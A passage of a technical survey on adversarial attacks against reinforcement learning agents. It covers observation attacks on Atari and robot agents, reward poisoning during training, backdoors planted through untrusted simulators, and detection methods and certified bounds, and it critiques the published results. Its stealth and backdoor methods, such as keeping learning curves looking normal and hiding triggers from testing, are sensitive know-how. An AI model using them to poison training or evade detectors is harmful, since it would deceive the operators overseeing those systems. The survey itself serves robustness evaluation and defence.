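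They also prove that an optimal director produces an optimal attack if the actor solves its own problem exactly. In practice, the actor uses a gradient search through the victim's network and may miss a suitable observation. The method also needs access to that network, unlike the 2021 attack.

Sun and colleagues tested both learned attacks on the same four robot tasks, with the same limits on the false observations. The table gives the average total reward over 50 episodes.

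| Robot | Numbers observed | No attack | MAD | Robust Sarsa | 2021 learned attack | Director and actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 3,167 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker | 17 | 4,472 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 7,117 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 111 | 5,687 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

The director's advantage over the older attack was largest on Ant, which has by far the largest observation. On HalfCheetah, the older attack reduced the agent's reward more. Since both methods have an optimal formulation, a perfectly trained director would have done at least as well as the older attack. The reward of −356 under the director's attack is therefore at least 300 points above the worst case for the agent.

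Both learned attacks trained for the same number of steps on Atari games, but the older one failed almost completely. The victims were deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate the value of each action and choose the one with the highest estimate.

| Game | Largest change per pixel (scale 0 to 1) | No attack | Gradient attack of Huang and colleagues | 2021 learned attack | Director and actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
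| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −10 | 20 | −21 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 34 | 9 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 17,012 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 3,820 | 8,152 | 2,304 |

A Pong score of −21 is the lowest possible, so the director's attack is optimal in that game. The limit on the change, 0.0002, is only about a twentieth of one brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image, so the attacker would have to alter the image after the software has converted it to a finer scale.

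An evaluator who ran only the 2021 attack on Pong would have seen the score fall from 21 to 20 and concluded that the agent was robust.

### Stronger attacks on Atari in 2026

By 2026 the director and actor had become a baseline for newer methods to beat. He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, present an attack called AAT that learns from recordings of other attacks. They recorded 40,000 episodes in which four existing methods or random noise disturbed the victim. From these recordings they estimate the "advantage" of each manipulation $\delta$, which is how much more it achieves than the recordings would lead one to expect in that situation:

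$$A = Q(s,a,\delta) - V(s,a), \qquad \tilde A = \frac{A}{1 + \lambda |A|}$$

The second formula keeps every estimate between $-1/\lambda$ and $1/\lambda$, so that one large overestimate cannot dominate the training. A transformer, a neural network for sequences, then generates each manipulation from the states, actions and manipulations of the last 5, 10 and 20 steps. During an attack, another network predicts the highest advantage available in the current state, and the transformer generates a manipulation to match that advantage.

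The victims in the main comparison are agents trained to play Breakout with DQN, A3C, TRPO or PPO, and the attacker has full access to their networks. Each result is an average over ten runs. Of the two earlier attacks, TSGE trains a separate deceptive policy, and AdvRL-GAN uses a generative network to produce false observations.

| Attack | DQN | A3C | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 355.8 | 384.5 | 415.6 | 426.6 |
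| Fast gradient sign method | 34.3 | 35.5 | 34.6 | 40.6 |
| Director and actor | 46.4 | 53.9 | 48.0 | 65.7 |
| AdvRL-GAN | 32.4 | 9.1 | 34.0 | 38.2 |
| TSGE | 6.4 | 15.3 | 25.5 | 34.3 |
| AAT | 6.6 | 8.2 | 6.0 | 6.9 |

AAT is much stronger than the other attacks against the TRPO and PPO victims, but TSGE does equally well against DQN, and AdvRL-GAN comes within a point of AAT against A3C. When the attacker has no access to the victim and must practise on a substitute, AAT is the strongest attack against all four. The victims then score 20 to 28 under AAT, compared with 118 to 130 under the fast gradient sign method. AAT is also faster, taking 1.6 milliseconds per manipulation in Pong, compared with 5.3 for the gradient method.

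The director's scores are harder to trust. Under the same limit, a well-trained director should never do worse than a gradient method that ignores the future, yet here it does worse against all four victims. In Sun and colleagues' own Breakout test, on a victim trained by a related algorithm, the director left the victim with 44 points and the gradient attack left it with 86. The two papers also measure the size of a manipulation differently. I suspect the 2026 baseline was undertrained, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

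Against a fixed victim without memory, at least one optimal attack depends only on the current state. This doesn't fit the explanation by He and colleagues that the director is weak because it has no memory and chooses each manipulation without regard to earlier ones. The history that AAT uses may make a good attack easier to learn, but a good attack doesn't require it.

AAT itself has no optimal formulation and depends heavily on the recordings it learns from. In Seaquest, one DQN victim scored 2,385 without an attack. AAT cut this to 360 after learning from recordings in which the victim had lost more than 80% of its reward, and to 367 after learning from recordings of moderately successful attacks. When AAT learned from random attacks that had reduced the victim's reward by at most half, the victim still scored 2,326.

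### Agents with a learned world model

Some newer agents learn a model of their environment and act on an internal summary of everything they have seen. One false frame influences such an agent less, because the summary blends it with many others. *CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attacks one of these agents, DreamerV3, with full access to its network.

They first take 600 frames from an undisturbed run and, for each one, use gradients to find a change to the image that lowers the victim's estimate of its future reward. Each image has 12,288 numbers, but the 600 changes are largely combinations of a few shared patterns, and the method keeps the 32 most important. During the attack, it searches only for the best mixture of those 32 patterns. It keeps three quarters of the previous frame's mixture so that the disturbance changes smoothly.

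Every attack in the comparison could change each pixel by up to 24 of 255 brightness levels. The figures are averages over five episodes.

| Attack | Walking robot | Pong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 952 | 21 |
| MAD | 935 | 7 |
| Director and actor | 787 | 17 |
| One fixed pattern on every frame (UAP-RL) | 731 | 18 |
| CIVA | 704 | 3 |

The attacks began at step 200 of 1,000. If the walker earns its reward at a steady rate, it had earned about 190 points by then, and CIVA removed about a third of the rest.

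DreamerV3 still won its games under a pixel limit about 470 times the one under which the director reduced a DQN agent to −21 in Pong. This may be because CIVA doesn't plan, rather than because world-model agents are robust. CIVA makes the victim pessimistic one frame at a time, and a pessimistic agent may still act well. One of Wang and colleagues' tests also suggests this. When the attack searched over all 12,288 numbers, the walker kept 832 points, although the wider search could have chosen any manipulation that the narrower one found. Either the wider search was poor or lowering the victim's estimate further doesn't lower its reward.

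The director's score of 17 is also weak evidence of the agent's worst-case value. Sun and colleagues proved their guarantee for victims that respond only to the current observation. DreamerV3 has memory, so to plan properly the attacker would also need the victim's internal summary of past observations, which an evaluator testing its own agent can supply. Nobody has trained such an attack yet, so the worst-case value of these agents could be far below the published figures.

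### Mistaking a weak search for a robust victim

Any attack found by a search gives only an upper bound on the victim's worst-case value, and that bound can be far too high. Zhang and colleagues trained one version of the Ant robot to withstand learned attacks, then tested it against hundreds of attackers. The lowest average reward in those tests was 3,765, but the director's attack later reduced the average to 220 under the same limit.

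An evaluator can often tell that a search has stopped short of the optimal attack, most clearly when more training still lowers the victim's value. When He and colleagues compared two versions of AAT on Breakout, the scores looked alike for the first 1,000 iterations and settled only after about 4,000. An evaluator needs a flat curve before reporting a result, but a flat curve isn't sufficient because training can also get stuck.

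In Zhang and colleagues' full results, Robust Sarsa, a simpler attack, beat the learned attack in 5 of the 28 combinations of robot and training method. Random variation between episodes could explain most of those gaps, but on one version of the Walker, the learned attack left the agent with 3,663 points and Robust Sarsa left it with 3,239, a difference of about 2.6 standard errors. The learned attack should have been at least as strong, so its training had probably not finished.

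For this reason, an evaluator should run several attacks and report the lowest result. He and colleagues tested 12 defended Pong agents, and AAT was the strongest attack on eight of them. Gradient methods would have been badly misleading. One defended agent scored 17.9 without an attack and 16.1 under the fast gradient sign method, but −10.2 under AAT.

At least one of the attacks should be a kind that the victim was not trained against. Sun and colleagues trained a Hopper agent against their director. The agent scored 2,521 points when the director attacked it, but only 1,529 under the older learned attack, which is normally weaker.

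Results that change with the random seed are a warning too. Training varies so much that Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents for each method and reported the one with median robustness. That is a fair way to compare training methods, but anyone deploying a particular agent needs the figure for that agent. The evaluator should also repeat the attack with several seeds and look at single episodes as well as the average. One HalfCheetah agent averaged 2,170 under Robust Sarsa with a standard deviation of 2,097, so the attack must have ruined some episodes and had little effect on others. Under the learned attack, the same agent averaged 2,709 with a standard deviation of 80. An attacker who could combine the two might do much more damage than either attack alone.

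### Checking against known answers and lower bounds

An evaluator should first test the attack-learning program on a problem with a known answer. The repeated-sweep calculation of Zhang and colleagues gives the exact worst case for any small environment, so the evaluator can run the program on the same environment and compare the two results. In the earlier example with actions $a$, $b$ and $c$, the exact answer is 0. A result of 0.5 would mean that the program had chosen $c$, the short-sighted action. This test catches programming errors and short-sighted objectives, but a program that passes it can still fail on images.

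For a large agent, the only protection against an undiscovered attack is a certified lower bound, a value that no permitted attack can take the victim below. The analytic bound from Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper is one, though it is usually too loose to help. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, get tighter bounds by changing the victim. They work with agents that estimate action values, and they average each estimate over many copies of the observation with random noise added:

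$$\tilde Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\Delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[Q(s+\Delta, a)\big]$$

The smoothed agent takes the action with the highest average. Because averages over noise change slowly as the observation changes, no false observation within a distance

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\tilde Q(s,a_1)-V_{\min}}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}\right) - \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\tilde Q(s,a_2)-V_{\min}}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}\right)\right]$$

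can alter its choice. Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the best and second-best actions, $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$ are the limits of the value estimates, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

Suppose the estimates run from 0 to 10, the best two actions have averages of 8 and 5, and $\sigma = 0.1$. Then $r = 0.05 \times (0.84 - 0) = 0.042$. This radius is a straight-line distance over the whole observation, so if it is spread evenly over 28,224 numbers, each can change by 0.00025. That is slightly more than the limit under which the director won every game of Pong. If the averages were 8 and 7, the radius would shrink to 0.016.

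More noise makes the averages smoother but also brings them closer together, so the evaluator has to balance the two effects. The averages also have to be estimated from samples. With 10,000 samples and a 0.1% chance of error in each estimate, the standard formula gives a margin of error of about 1.9% of the range either way. Two actions whose averages differ by less than 3.7% of the range then get no certificate, and in many games most single moves make a smaller difference than that. Wu and colleagues found that the certified radius in Pong rises and falls periodically, probably with the position of the ball.

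A stable action in each state is not yet a bound on reward. One of their methods treats the whole episode as a single function of all the manipulations. If the victim adds fresh noise to every observation before acting, then over $H$ steps an attacker who moves each observation by at most $\varepsilon$ can lower the expected return by at most

$$\big(J_{\max}-J_{\min}\big)\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{H}}{\sigma}$$

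where $J_{\min}$ and $J_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest possible returns. With $\sigma = 0.1$, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 500 steps, that is 18% of the range. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it is 178%, which is no guarantee at all. Wu and colleagues also bound a percentile of the return, which is tighter.

Another of their methods works state by state. If the certified radius at a state exceeds $\varepsilon$, the attacker cannot change the victim's action there. Otherwise, the search has to follow every action the attacker might induce. The lowest total reward it finds is an absolute lower bound on the victim's reward under attack. Ten uncertain states with two possible actions each give 1,024 branches, so the method suits short episodes and agents that are already fairly robust.

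They applied these methods to nine training algorithms in two Atari games, a highway simulator and CartPole, and report that the bounds often came close to what real attacks achieved, so the evaluator knows the worst case almost exactly in those cases. For example, if the certificate guarantees 40 points and the best attack found lowers the score to 55, the worst case lies between 40 and 55. If the certificate guarantees only −300, the evaluator should report that the worst case is unknown.

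The two figures must describe the same agent under the same limit. The certificate covers the smoothed agent, so the evaluator has to attack that agent, not the original. Wu and colleagues clip the network's value estimates to limits taken from a sample of states, so the certificate holds for the clipped agent even if the unclipped estimates exceed those limits in other states.

### Measuring stealth with an independent detector

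A learned attack gives a valid upper bound under a stealth limit only if it stays within that limit. Testing the attack on the detector it was trained to avoid can't establish this, because it may have learned what that detector misses. Franzmeyer and colleagues' learned illusory attacks have a similar weakness. A lower bound doesn't have this problem, because a certificate that holds without the stealth limit also covers every stealthy attack.

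Wang and colleagues measured how much the disturbance changes between frames and how similar the altered image is to the original, but did not test against a detector. The fixed pattern gets a perfect score for change between frames because it never changes, but its altered images are the least similar to the originals of any attack in their Pong test. A detector that averaged a few dozen frames might well find it immediately.

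He and colleagues have the better design. They gave 1,000 altered states from each attack to two detectors not used to train AAT, and conclude that AAT evades both effectively. However, their detection rate counts only altered states, so a detector that flags everything would score 100%. The evaluator also needs the share of normal states that each detector flags. Neither detector is designed to check how one observation follows from the last, which seems the natural way to look for manipulations correlated in time.

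In a stricter test, the evaluator would set a sequential detector's threshold using undisturbed episodes, then report its false alarms, its detection delay and the reward lost before the alarm. The evaluator could also train a new detector on recordings of the finished attack. The theory of information rates assumes that the detector knows exactly what the attack does, and a detector trained this way comes closest to meeting that assumption.

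## When the victim is still learning

If the victim is still learning, the attacker's problem is also an MDP, but unlike in the meta-MDP for fixed victims, the state must include what the victim has learned so far.

### Adding the learner to the attacker's state

*Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, the 2019 paper by Zhang and colleagues, set up this problem for learners that take in one data point at a time, such as programs that sort data into groups. The learner has a model $\theta_t$, and the attacker replaces each incoming data point $z_t$ with $z_t^\dagger$, which gives the update

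$$\theta_{t+1} = f(\theta_t, z_t^\dagger)$$

The attacker's state is the pair $(\theta_t, z_t)$. At each step, the attacker incurs a penalty with two terms. The first measures how far the model is from the one the attacker wants. The second encourages stealth by measuring how much the attacker altered the data point. A weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

In one test, the data came from two groups centred at −1 and +1, and the attacker wanted the learner to place the centres at −3 and +3. Over 500 data points, the total discounted cost was 3,643 with no attack, 3,372 for an attacker who minimised each step's cost separately, and 1,265 for one who planned ahead. The short-sighted attacker altered each point slightly and never moved the centres far. The planner made large, high-cost changes early and then held the centres in place at low cost. It had to estimate the distribution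 of future data as it went, yet an attacker who knew all the data in advance did less than 1% better, at 1,256.

In that model, the next data point doesn't depend on what the learner has learned. A reinforcement learning agent chooses its own actions, so its current policy also determines which states it visits and what it can learn there. Zhang and colleagues take this into account in their 2020 paper on reward poisoning. Their victim uses Q-learning with a learning rate $\alpha$, and the attacker adds $\delta_t$ to each reward:

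$$Q_{t+1}(s_t,a_t) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_t(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\Big(r_t + \delta_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_t(s_{t+1},a')\Big)$$

The maximum on the right spreads the error from a false reward to other entries of the table, because an action's value depends on the value of the state it leads to.

Before choosing $\delta_t$, the attacker sees

$$\xi_t = (s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, r_t, Q_t)$$

It wants to force a target policy on the victim for as many steps as possible. If $\mathcal{Q}^\dagger$ is the set of tables that rank the target actions first, the attacker solves

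$$\min\; \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \mathbf{1}\{Q_t \notin \mathcal{Q}^\dagger\} \quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta_t| \le \Delta$$

There is no discounting here, so the sum is finite only if the victim eventually adopts the target policy for good.

Including the learner's table in the attacker's state makes the problem enormous. A learner on the lava grid has a table of 500 numbers, one for each of five actions in 100 cells. Even if each number could take only ten values, there would be $10^{500}$ possible tables. For a deep Q-network, the attacker's state has to include the network's weights and the experience the agent stores for training.

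### How large a false reward has to be

Adding $\Delta$ to every reward forever raises every value by $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. Zhang and colleagues prove that no sequence of false rewards within the cap can do more than this in the long run. If $Q^*$ is the table of true optimal values, then from some step onwards

$$|Q_t(s,a) - Q^*(s,a)| \le \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

To reverse the ranking of two actions, the attacker can raise one value and lower the other by this amount. The victim therefore ends up with its optimal policy, whatever the attacker does, if

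$$\Delta < \frac{1-\gamma}{2}\,\min_s\Big[Q^*(s,\pi^*(s)) - \max_{a \ne \pi^*(s)} Q^*(s,a)\Big]$$

If $\gamma = 0.9$ and the best action leads by 1 in every state, any cap below 0.05 is safe. Designers can apply this result by choosing rewards that clearly separate good actions from bad ones.

The guarantee concerns only the end of training, so the victim may behave badly for a long time before then. It also requires a learning rate that shrinks in a prescribed way. Many agents use a constant rate, and in a noisy environment their tables never stop changing.

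For a given target policy, let $G$ be the largest lead in value that the attacker has to overturn in any state. Every attack fails if $\Delta$ is below $(1-\gamma)G/2$, and some attack succeeds if $\Delta$ is above $(1+\gamma)G/2$. The second threshold is 19 times the first when $\gamma = 0.9$ and 199 times when $\gamma = 0.99$, so the theory doesn't determine whether an attack can succeed for a wide range of $\Delta$. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) gives a tight characterisation for linear MDPs.

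Zhang and colleagues illustrate the thresholds with a row of five cells. Each move costs 0.1, and reaching the goal at the right-hand end earns 1. The attacker wants the agent to head right as usual, except in the leftmost cell, where it should keep walking into the wall. The two thresholds are 0.0069 and 0.132. In tests, attacks also succeeded with a cap of 0.1, which is in the undecided range between them.

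### Why it helps to watch the learner

A fixed attack always gives the same false reward for the same state, action and next state. In an adaptive attack, the false reward also depends on the learner's current table. In the five-cell example, the table did not match the target for an average of 9,430 steps under a fixed attack and 30.4 under an adaptive one.

These two figures overstate the adaptive attack's advantage, because its cap was 1 and the fixed attack's was 0.2. A fairer test used a cap of 2 for both, on rows of 3 to 12 cells. The time the best fixed attack needed grew exponentially with the row's length, while the adaptive attack's time grew linearly. With a cap of 0.1 on the five-cell row, adaptive attacks did no better than fixed ones.

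The fixed attack is slow because it has to wait for the learner to reach the leftmost cell. Once the learner heads right everywhere else, it reaches that cell only through random exploration. The agents in these tests chose a random action 10% of the time, so they moved left on 5% of steps. Each extra cell multiplies the expected wait by about $0.95/0.05 = 19$. An adaptive attacker can reward leftward moves first, teach the agent what to do in the leftmost cell, and then train it to move right again everywhere else.

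The paper proves that, with a large enough cap, its adaptive attack needs at most

$$\frac{k|S||A|H}{1-q} + \frac{|A|}{1-q}\left(\frac{|A|}{q}\right)^{k} D$$

steps on average. Here $k$ is the number of states where the attacker cares about the action, $H$ is the maximum episode length, $q$ is the probability of exploring, and $D$ is the longest expected travel time between two states. In environments such as grids, this is polynomial in the number of states if $k$ is small. It is exponential in $k$, though. With two actions and $q = 0.1$, each additional target state multiplies the second term by 20.

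The claim that fixed attacks *require* exponential time has weaker support. The general theorem gives only an upper limit on the time one particular fixed attack takes, which can't show that the attack is slow. The evidence that fixed attacks are slow comes from the calculation and experiments on rows of cells, and it is convincing for that case.

An evaluator searching for an adaptive attack can easily miss one that exists. Zhang and colleagues trained an attacker with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but in four tests the attacker never taught the victim all the target actions. When they started the same algorithm from their hand-designed attack, it succeeded, and on one ten-by-ten grid it cut the time from about 1,000 steps to 500.

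This attacker must also know the environment and see the victim's table. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) removes both requirements. Its attacker manipulates a sequence of learners without knowing their algorithm or, at first, their environment, and provably performs nearly as well as the best attack that has this knowledge.

### What counts as stealthy during training

A detector for a fixed victim compares its observations with the environment's normal behaviour. A learner may not yet know what is normal, especially if the attack begins on the first step. Researchers have therefore defined stealth in several other ways.

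The cap $\Delta$ limits each change to the reward, but an evaluator could also limit the total change or the number of altered steps. Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) take the last approach in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their attacks alter rewards on a small fraction of training steps and make several standard deep learning agents adopt poor policies. The attacks require no knowledge of the learning algorithm or the environment's dynamics.

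These measures can rank attacks differently. In the five-cell example, the adaptive attack succeeded in only 30 steps with a cap of 1 on each change, so it altered rewards by at most about 30 in total. The fixed attack could have altered them by up to 1,886. But a single change of 1 is ten times the normal penalty for a move, so somebody who checked individual rewards would notice the adaptive attack much more easily.

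Neither total includes the effort needed to keep the target policy in place. If the victim goes on learning from true rewards, it will eventually recover its old policy, so the attacker has to continue the attack. The attacker can stop if an engineer ends training and deploys the agent while it still follows the target policy.

Stealth can also mean that the learning curve looks normal. Engineers often monitor training by plotting the reward the agent receives, which a reward attacker controls. The fixed attack that Zhang and colleagues construct for their proof raises the value of every target action by $\Delta/(1+\gamma)$, or 0.105 when $\Delta = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, and lowers the value of the others by the same amount. An agent that starts in a middle cell of the row would then appear to earn 0.105 more than the true optimum. From the leftmost cell, where it walks into the wall forever,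 it would appear to earn only 0.033 less than the optimum. An evaluator can detect the attack by recalculating the reward from states and actions that the attacker can't alter.

### Normal performance except in chosen situations

Recalculating the reward doesn't help if the victim really performs well during the test. In a backdoor attack, the victim's policy works normally except in rare situations that the attacker chooses.

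Wei, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers*, study an attacker who supplies the policy $\pi^\dagger$ and can later make small changes to the environment's transition probabilities. Let $\kappa$ be the rule for making those changes, $V_1$ the attacker's value while the rule is active, $V_0$ the victim's value without it, and $V_0^*$ the best possible value of $V_0$. The attacker solves

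$$\max_{\pi^\dagger,\,\kappa} V_1(\pi^\dagger,\kappa) \quad\text{subject to}\quad V_0(\pi^\dagger) \ge (1-\varepsilon)V_0^*, \quad |P^\kappa(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)| \le d$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ lets the policy pass a performance test, and $d$ keeps the changes to the environment small. Wei and colleagues prove that this problem is equivalent to a constrained game in which one player chooses $\pi^\dagger$, the other chooses $\kappa$, and both receive the attacker's reward. Their algorithm finds a local optimum of this game, which may not be the worst case.

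In a small gridworld with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the planted policy earned 13.49 normally and 1.27 when the attacker intervened. A policy with no shortfall ($\varepsilon = 0$) still fell to 7.67, so much of the damage comes from the altered environment, and planting a policy makes it worse. The test exceeds its stated limit of $d = 0.2$, because one permitted change lowers the probability that a move goes as intended from 0.8 to 0.4.

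Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, consider an attacker who controls the simulator where the victim trains. Let $\pi^+$ be the policy that results and $\pi$ the policy that the same algorithm would learn in the honest environment $M$. The attacker wants the victim to take action $a^+$ in an altered version $\tilde s$ of any state $s$. For discrete actions, its two objectives are

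$$\text{success:}\;\; \min\, \mathbb{E}_s\big[1 - \pi^+(a^+ \mid \tilde s)\big] \qquad \text{stealth:}\;\; \min\, \mathbb{E}_s\big[\,|V^M_{\pi^+}(s) - V^M_{\pi}(s)|\,\big]$$

Assuming that choosing actions at random is never optimal in $M$, they prove that every optimal policy in the manipulated training environment takes $a^+$ in all the altered states and is also optimal in $M$. This falls slightly short of the stealth objective as written, because if honest training produced a mediocre policy, an optimal $\pi^+$ would stand out by performing better.

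Trained agents are only approximately optimal, but the measured returns fit the theory. In the honest environment, manipulated agents averaged 2,322 on Hopper, compared with 2,085 for normally trained agents. The averages were 1,628 and 1,736 on HalfCheetah, and 18,052 and 17,322 on the Atari game Q*bert. The altered states never occur in $M$, so evaluators who test an agent only there can't find the backdoor, however many episodes they run.

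### Attacks that work even when the victim knows

*Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* drops the stealth requirement. It assumes that the victim knows it is under attack and even knows the attacker's strategy, and studies how much damage the victim still cannot avoid.

Before training, the environment draws its true transition rule $X$ from a finite set of possibilities. The attacker makes the victim train under a rule $Y$, drawn from a distribution $P(Y \mid X)$, but the victim then has to act under $X$. Suppose there are two equally likely rules, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and the attacker always swaps them. A victim who knows this and trains under $X_2$ can conclude that the true rule is $X_1$, so the attack achieves nothing. If the attacker instead tosses a coin to decide which rule to show, the victim learns nothing about the true rule, even if it knows about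 the coin.

The argument measures what the victim can recover by the mutual information $I(X;Y)$, the average reduction in uncertainty about $X$ from seeing $Y$. Let $P_e$ be the error probability of the best possible guess at $X$. Suppose each rule has a different optimal policy, and using any other policy under that rule costs more than $\eta$ in at least one state. Then the victim's regret $R$, its expected loss of value in the worst state compared with knowing $X$, satisfies

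$$R \ge \eta P_e$$

Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how small the error can be. With entropy $H$ measured in bits and $N$ possible rules,

$$H(P_e) + P_e \log_2 N \;\ge\; H(X) - I(X;Y)$$

Better learning algorithms can't get around this limit, because they can't extract information that $Y$ doesn't contain. The paper also gives a simpler version, $P_e \ge (H(X \mid Y) - 1)/\log_2 N$, but it is useless for two equally likely rules, because it gives zero even when the victim has no information and guesses wrong half the time.

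The numerical example has three states, three actions and two such rules. The paper calculates the regret directly and reports 3.84, or 44.3% of the value without an attack. Its calculation appears to have stopped too early. The best state gives a reward of 0.95 per step, for a discounted total of 9.5 when $\gamma = 0.9$, but the paper reports 8.658. An exact calculation gives a regret of 4.2 out of 9.5, so the percentage barely changes. With $\eta = 0.77$ and $P_e = 0.5$, the theoretical bound guarantees a regret of only about 0.39.

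The attack does not have to be random. An attacker who always shows $X_2$, whatever the truth, is completely predictable but still leaves the victim with no information. A victim can undo a deterministic distortion only if it never makes two different truths look the same. In the paper, disguising $X_1$ as $X_2$ has a cost of 1.5 and the reverse has a cost of 2, so always showing $X_2$ has an average cost of 0.75, compared with 0.875 for the coin toss.

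Whether an attack is "invincible" also depends on what else the victim can observe. The paper suggests an attacker could produce a false rule by randomly relabelling the states and keeping those labels throughout training. In its example, the rewards remain genuine and each state-action pair has a different reward, so a victim who knew the reward rule could identify the true state from each reward and undo the relabelling.

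The strongest assumption is that the victim stops learning once it starts acting under the true rule. In the three-state example, each action has a deterministic outcome that differs between the two rules, so one step under the true rule is enough to tell them apart. A victim that made its first move as if $X_1$ were true, saw the result and then switched to the right policy would reduce its regret from 4.2 to about 0.74, so the attack is this damaging only if the victim stops learning when training ends.

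## Detecting the attack and choosing a policy that withstands it

A victim can defend itself by detecting the attack or by following a policy that loses little reward under it. Detection with CUSUM requires the environment's normal transition probabilities. An agent trained by Q-learning doesn't have them, because it learns only the value of each action in each state.

### Detection from learned values

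*Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* uses those learned values to detect attacks. The attacker first watches the system without interfering and estimates its transition probabilities. It then takes over the real system and shows the victim a simulation based on those estimates, so the victim's actions affect only the simulation.

The detector checks whether what the victim sees still satisfies the Bellman equation. If the victim takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives $r$ and then sees $s'$, it calculates the deviation

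$$d = \hat Q(s,a) - r - \gamma \hat V(s')$$

where $\hat Q$ is its table of values and $\hat V(s')$ is the value of the best action in $s'$. The victim averages these deviations separately for each pair of state and action, and ignores pairs it has seldom visited. It raises an alarm if any remaining average is further from zero than

$$(1+\gamma)\,\bar\epsilon$$

where $\bar\epsilon$ is an upper limit on the error in its table. Without an attack, no average can settle outside this range, because the error in $\hat Q$ contributes at most $\bar\epsilon$ and the error in $\hat V$ at most $\gamma\bar\epsilon$.

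An attack moves the average by an extra amount, the drift, which depends on the difference between the true probabilities $P$ and the attacker's estimates $\hat P$:

$$\Phi(s,a) = \Big|\sum_{s'} \big[P(s' \mid s,a) - \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\big]\big(r(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\big)\Big|$$

Here $V^*$ is the true value of each state under the best policy. Errors in the victim's table may hide part of the drift, so detection is certain in the long run only if the drift exceeds $2(1+\gamma)\bar\epsilon$. The paper requires the smallest drift over all pairs to exceed this threshold, because a victim with an arbitrary policy might visit only the pairs that the attacker has modelled best. In practice, one badly modelled pair is enough for detection if the victim keeps visiting it.

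Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\bar\epsilon = 0.1$, so the alarm threshold is 0.19 and any drift above 0.38 guarantees detection. An action with no immediate reward leads to a state with value 10 with probability 0.8 and to one with value 5 with probability 0.2. If the attacker simulates probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the drift is 0.45 and the victim will detect the attack. With 0.75 and 0.25, the drift is 0.225, which may escape detection. If both states had value 10, the drift would be zero for any simulated probabilities. This detector therefore misses any false simulation that leaves the expected value unchanged, even one that CUSUM would catch easily.

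The attacker's disguise improves the longer it watches. Its best method is simply to count how often each transition occurs, and after $t_b$ observations the resulting drift is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{t_b}$. The error in the victim's table shrinks in the same way with its own training time $t_a$. To keep its advantage, the victim needs a training time of order

$$t_a = \Theta\!\left(t_b\,\frac{(1+\gamma)^2}{(1-\gamma)^3}\right)$$

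where $\Theta$ means "proportional to, for large values". An attacker who watches twice as long forces the victim to train for twice as long. This is time spent learning before the attack, and not the delay between the attack and the alarm, for which the paper gives no formula.

The other factor in the formula is 3,610 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and about four million for $\gamma = 0.99$. It is less trustworthy than the proportionality to $t_b$ because the derivation treats the drift as independent of $\gamma$, even though the drift contains $V^*$, which depends on $\gamma$. The paper also doesn't fully prove its claim that no detector could need less training. Its proof assumes that any detector must satisfy this one's condition for success, so it doesn't rule out a detector that works differently.

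The paper tests the method on a random walk over 11 positions with three possible moves. A victim trained for 5,000 steps detected an attacker who had watched for 1,000 steps. Across many combinations of training times, with 1,000 trials each, the boundary between frequent and rare detection was close to a straight line, as the theory predicts. If the two end positions trap the walker, as the paper describes, an attacker who has seen this happen knows those transitions exactly, so the smallest drift is zero. The formal condition then fails in this test, but the detector still succeeds because it uses the largest deviation.

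### Late attacks and false alarms

An attacker who interferes on only a fraction $f$ of steps is harder to detect, because the average moves by $f$ times the drift. When $f$ is one half, a drift of 0.45 becomes 0.225. The victim can compensate for this by training about four times as long, which halves the error in its table.

The paper proves that an attack which starts late is still detectable eventually, but detection can take a long time. If the victim has already visited a pair 10,000 times under normal conditions, an attack with a drift of 0.45 needs about 54,000 more visits to move the overall average by 0.38. CUSUM avoids this problem because its total never falls below zero. A Bellman detector could average over a window of recent visits instead, but the averages would be noisier.

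Noise can cause a false alarm because a single large average is enough to trigger one. Suppose the victim's table is accurate and the deviations have a standard deviation of 1. After 100 visits to each of the random walk's 33 state-action pairs, the chance that at least one average passes 0.19 is about 86%. After 1,000 visits to each, the chance is negligible. The minimum number of visits is therefore an important setting, but the paper doesn't specify it. Its guarantee against false alarms holds only as the number of visits grows without limit.

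More data can't correct a wrong value of $\bar\epsilon$. If the error in the table is 0.3 but $\bar\epsilon$ is set to 0.1, an average can settle as far out as 0.57, and the alarm then sounds permanently with no attacker present. Setting $\bar\epsilon$ too high lets more attacks through. For a small table the victim can estimate the error statistically, but nobody has a reliable way to bound the error of a large neural network in every state. The detector also can't distinguish an attacker from a worn motor, since both change the transitions. The paper leaves detecting such ordinary changes to future work.

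### Committing to a policy first

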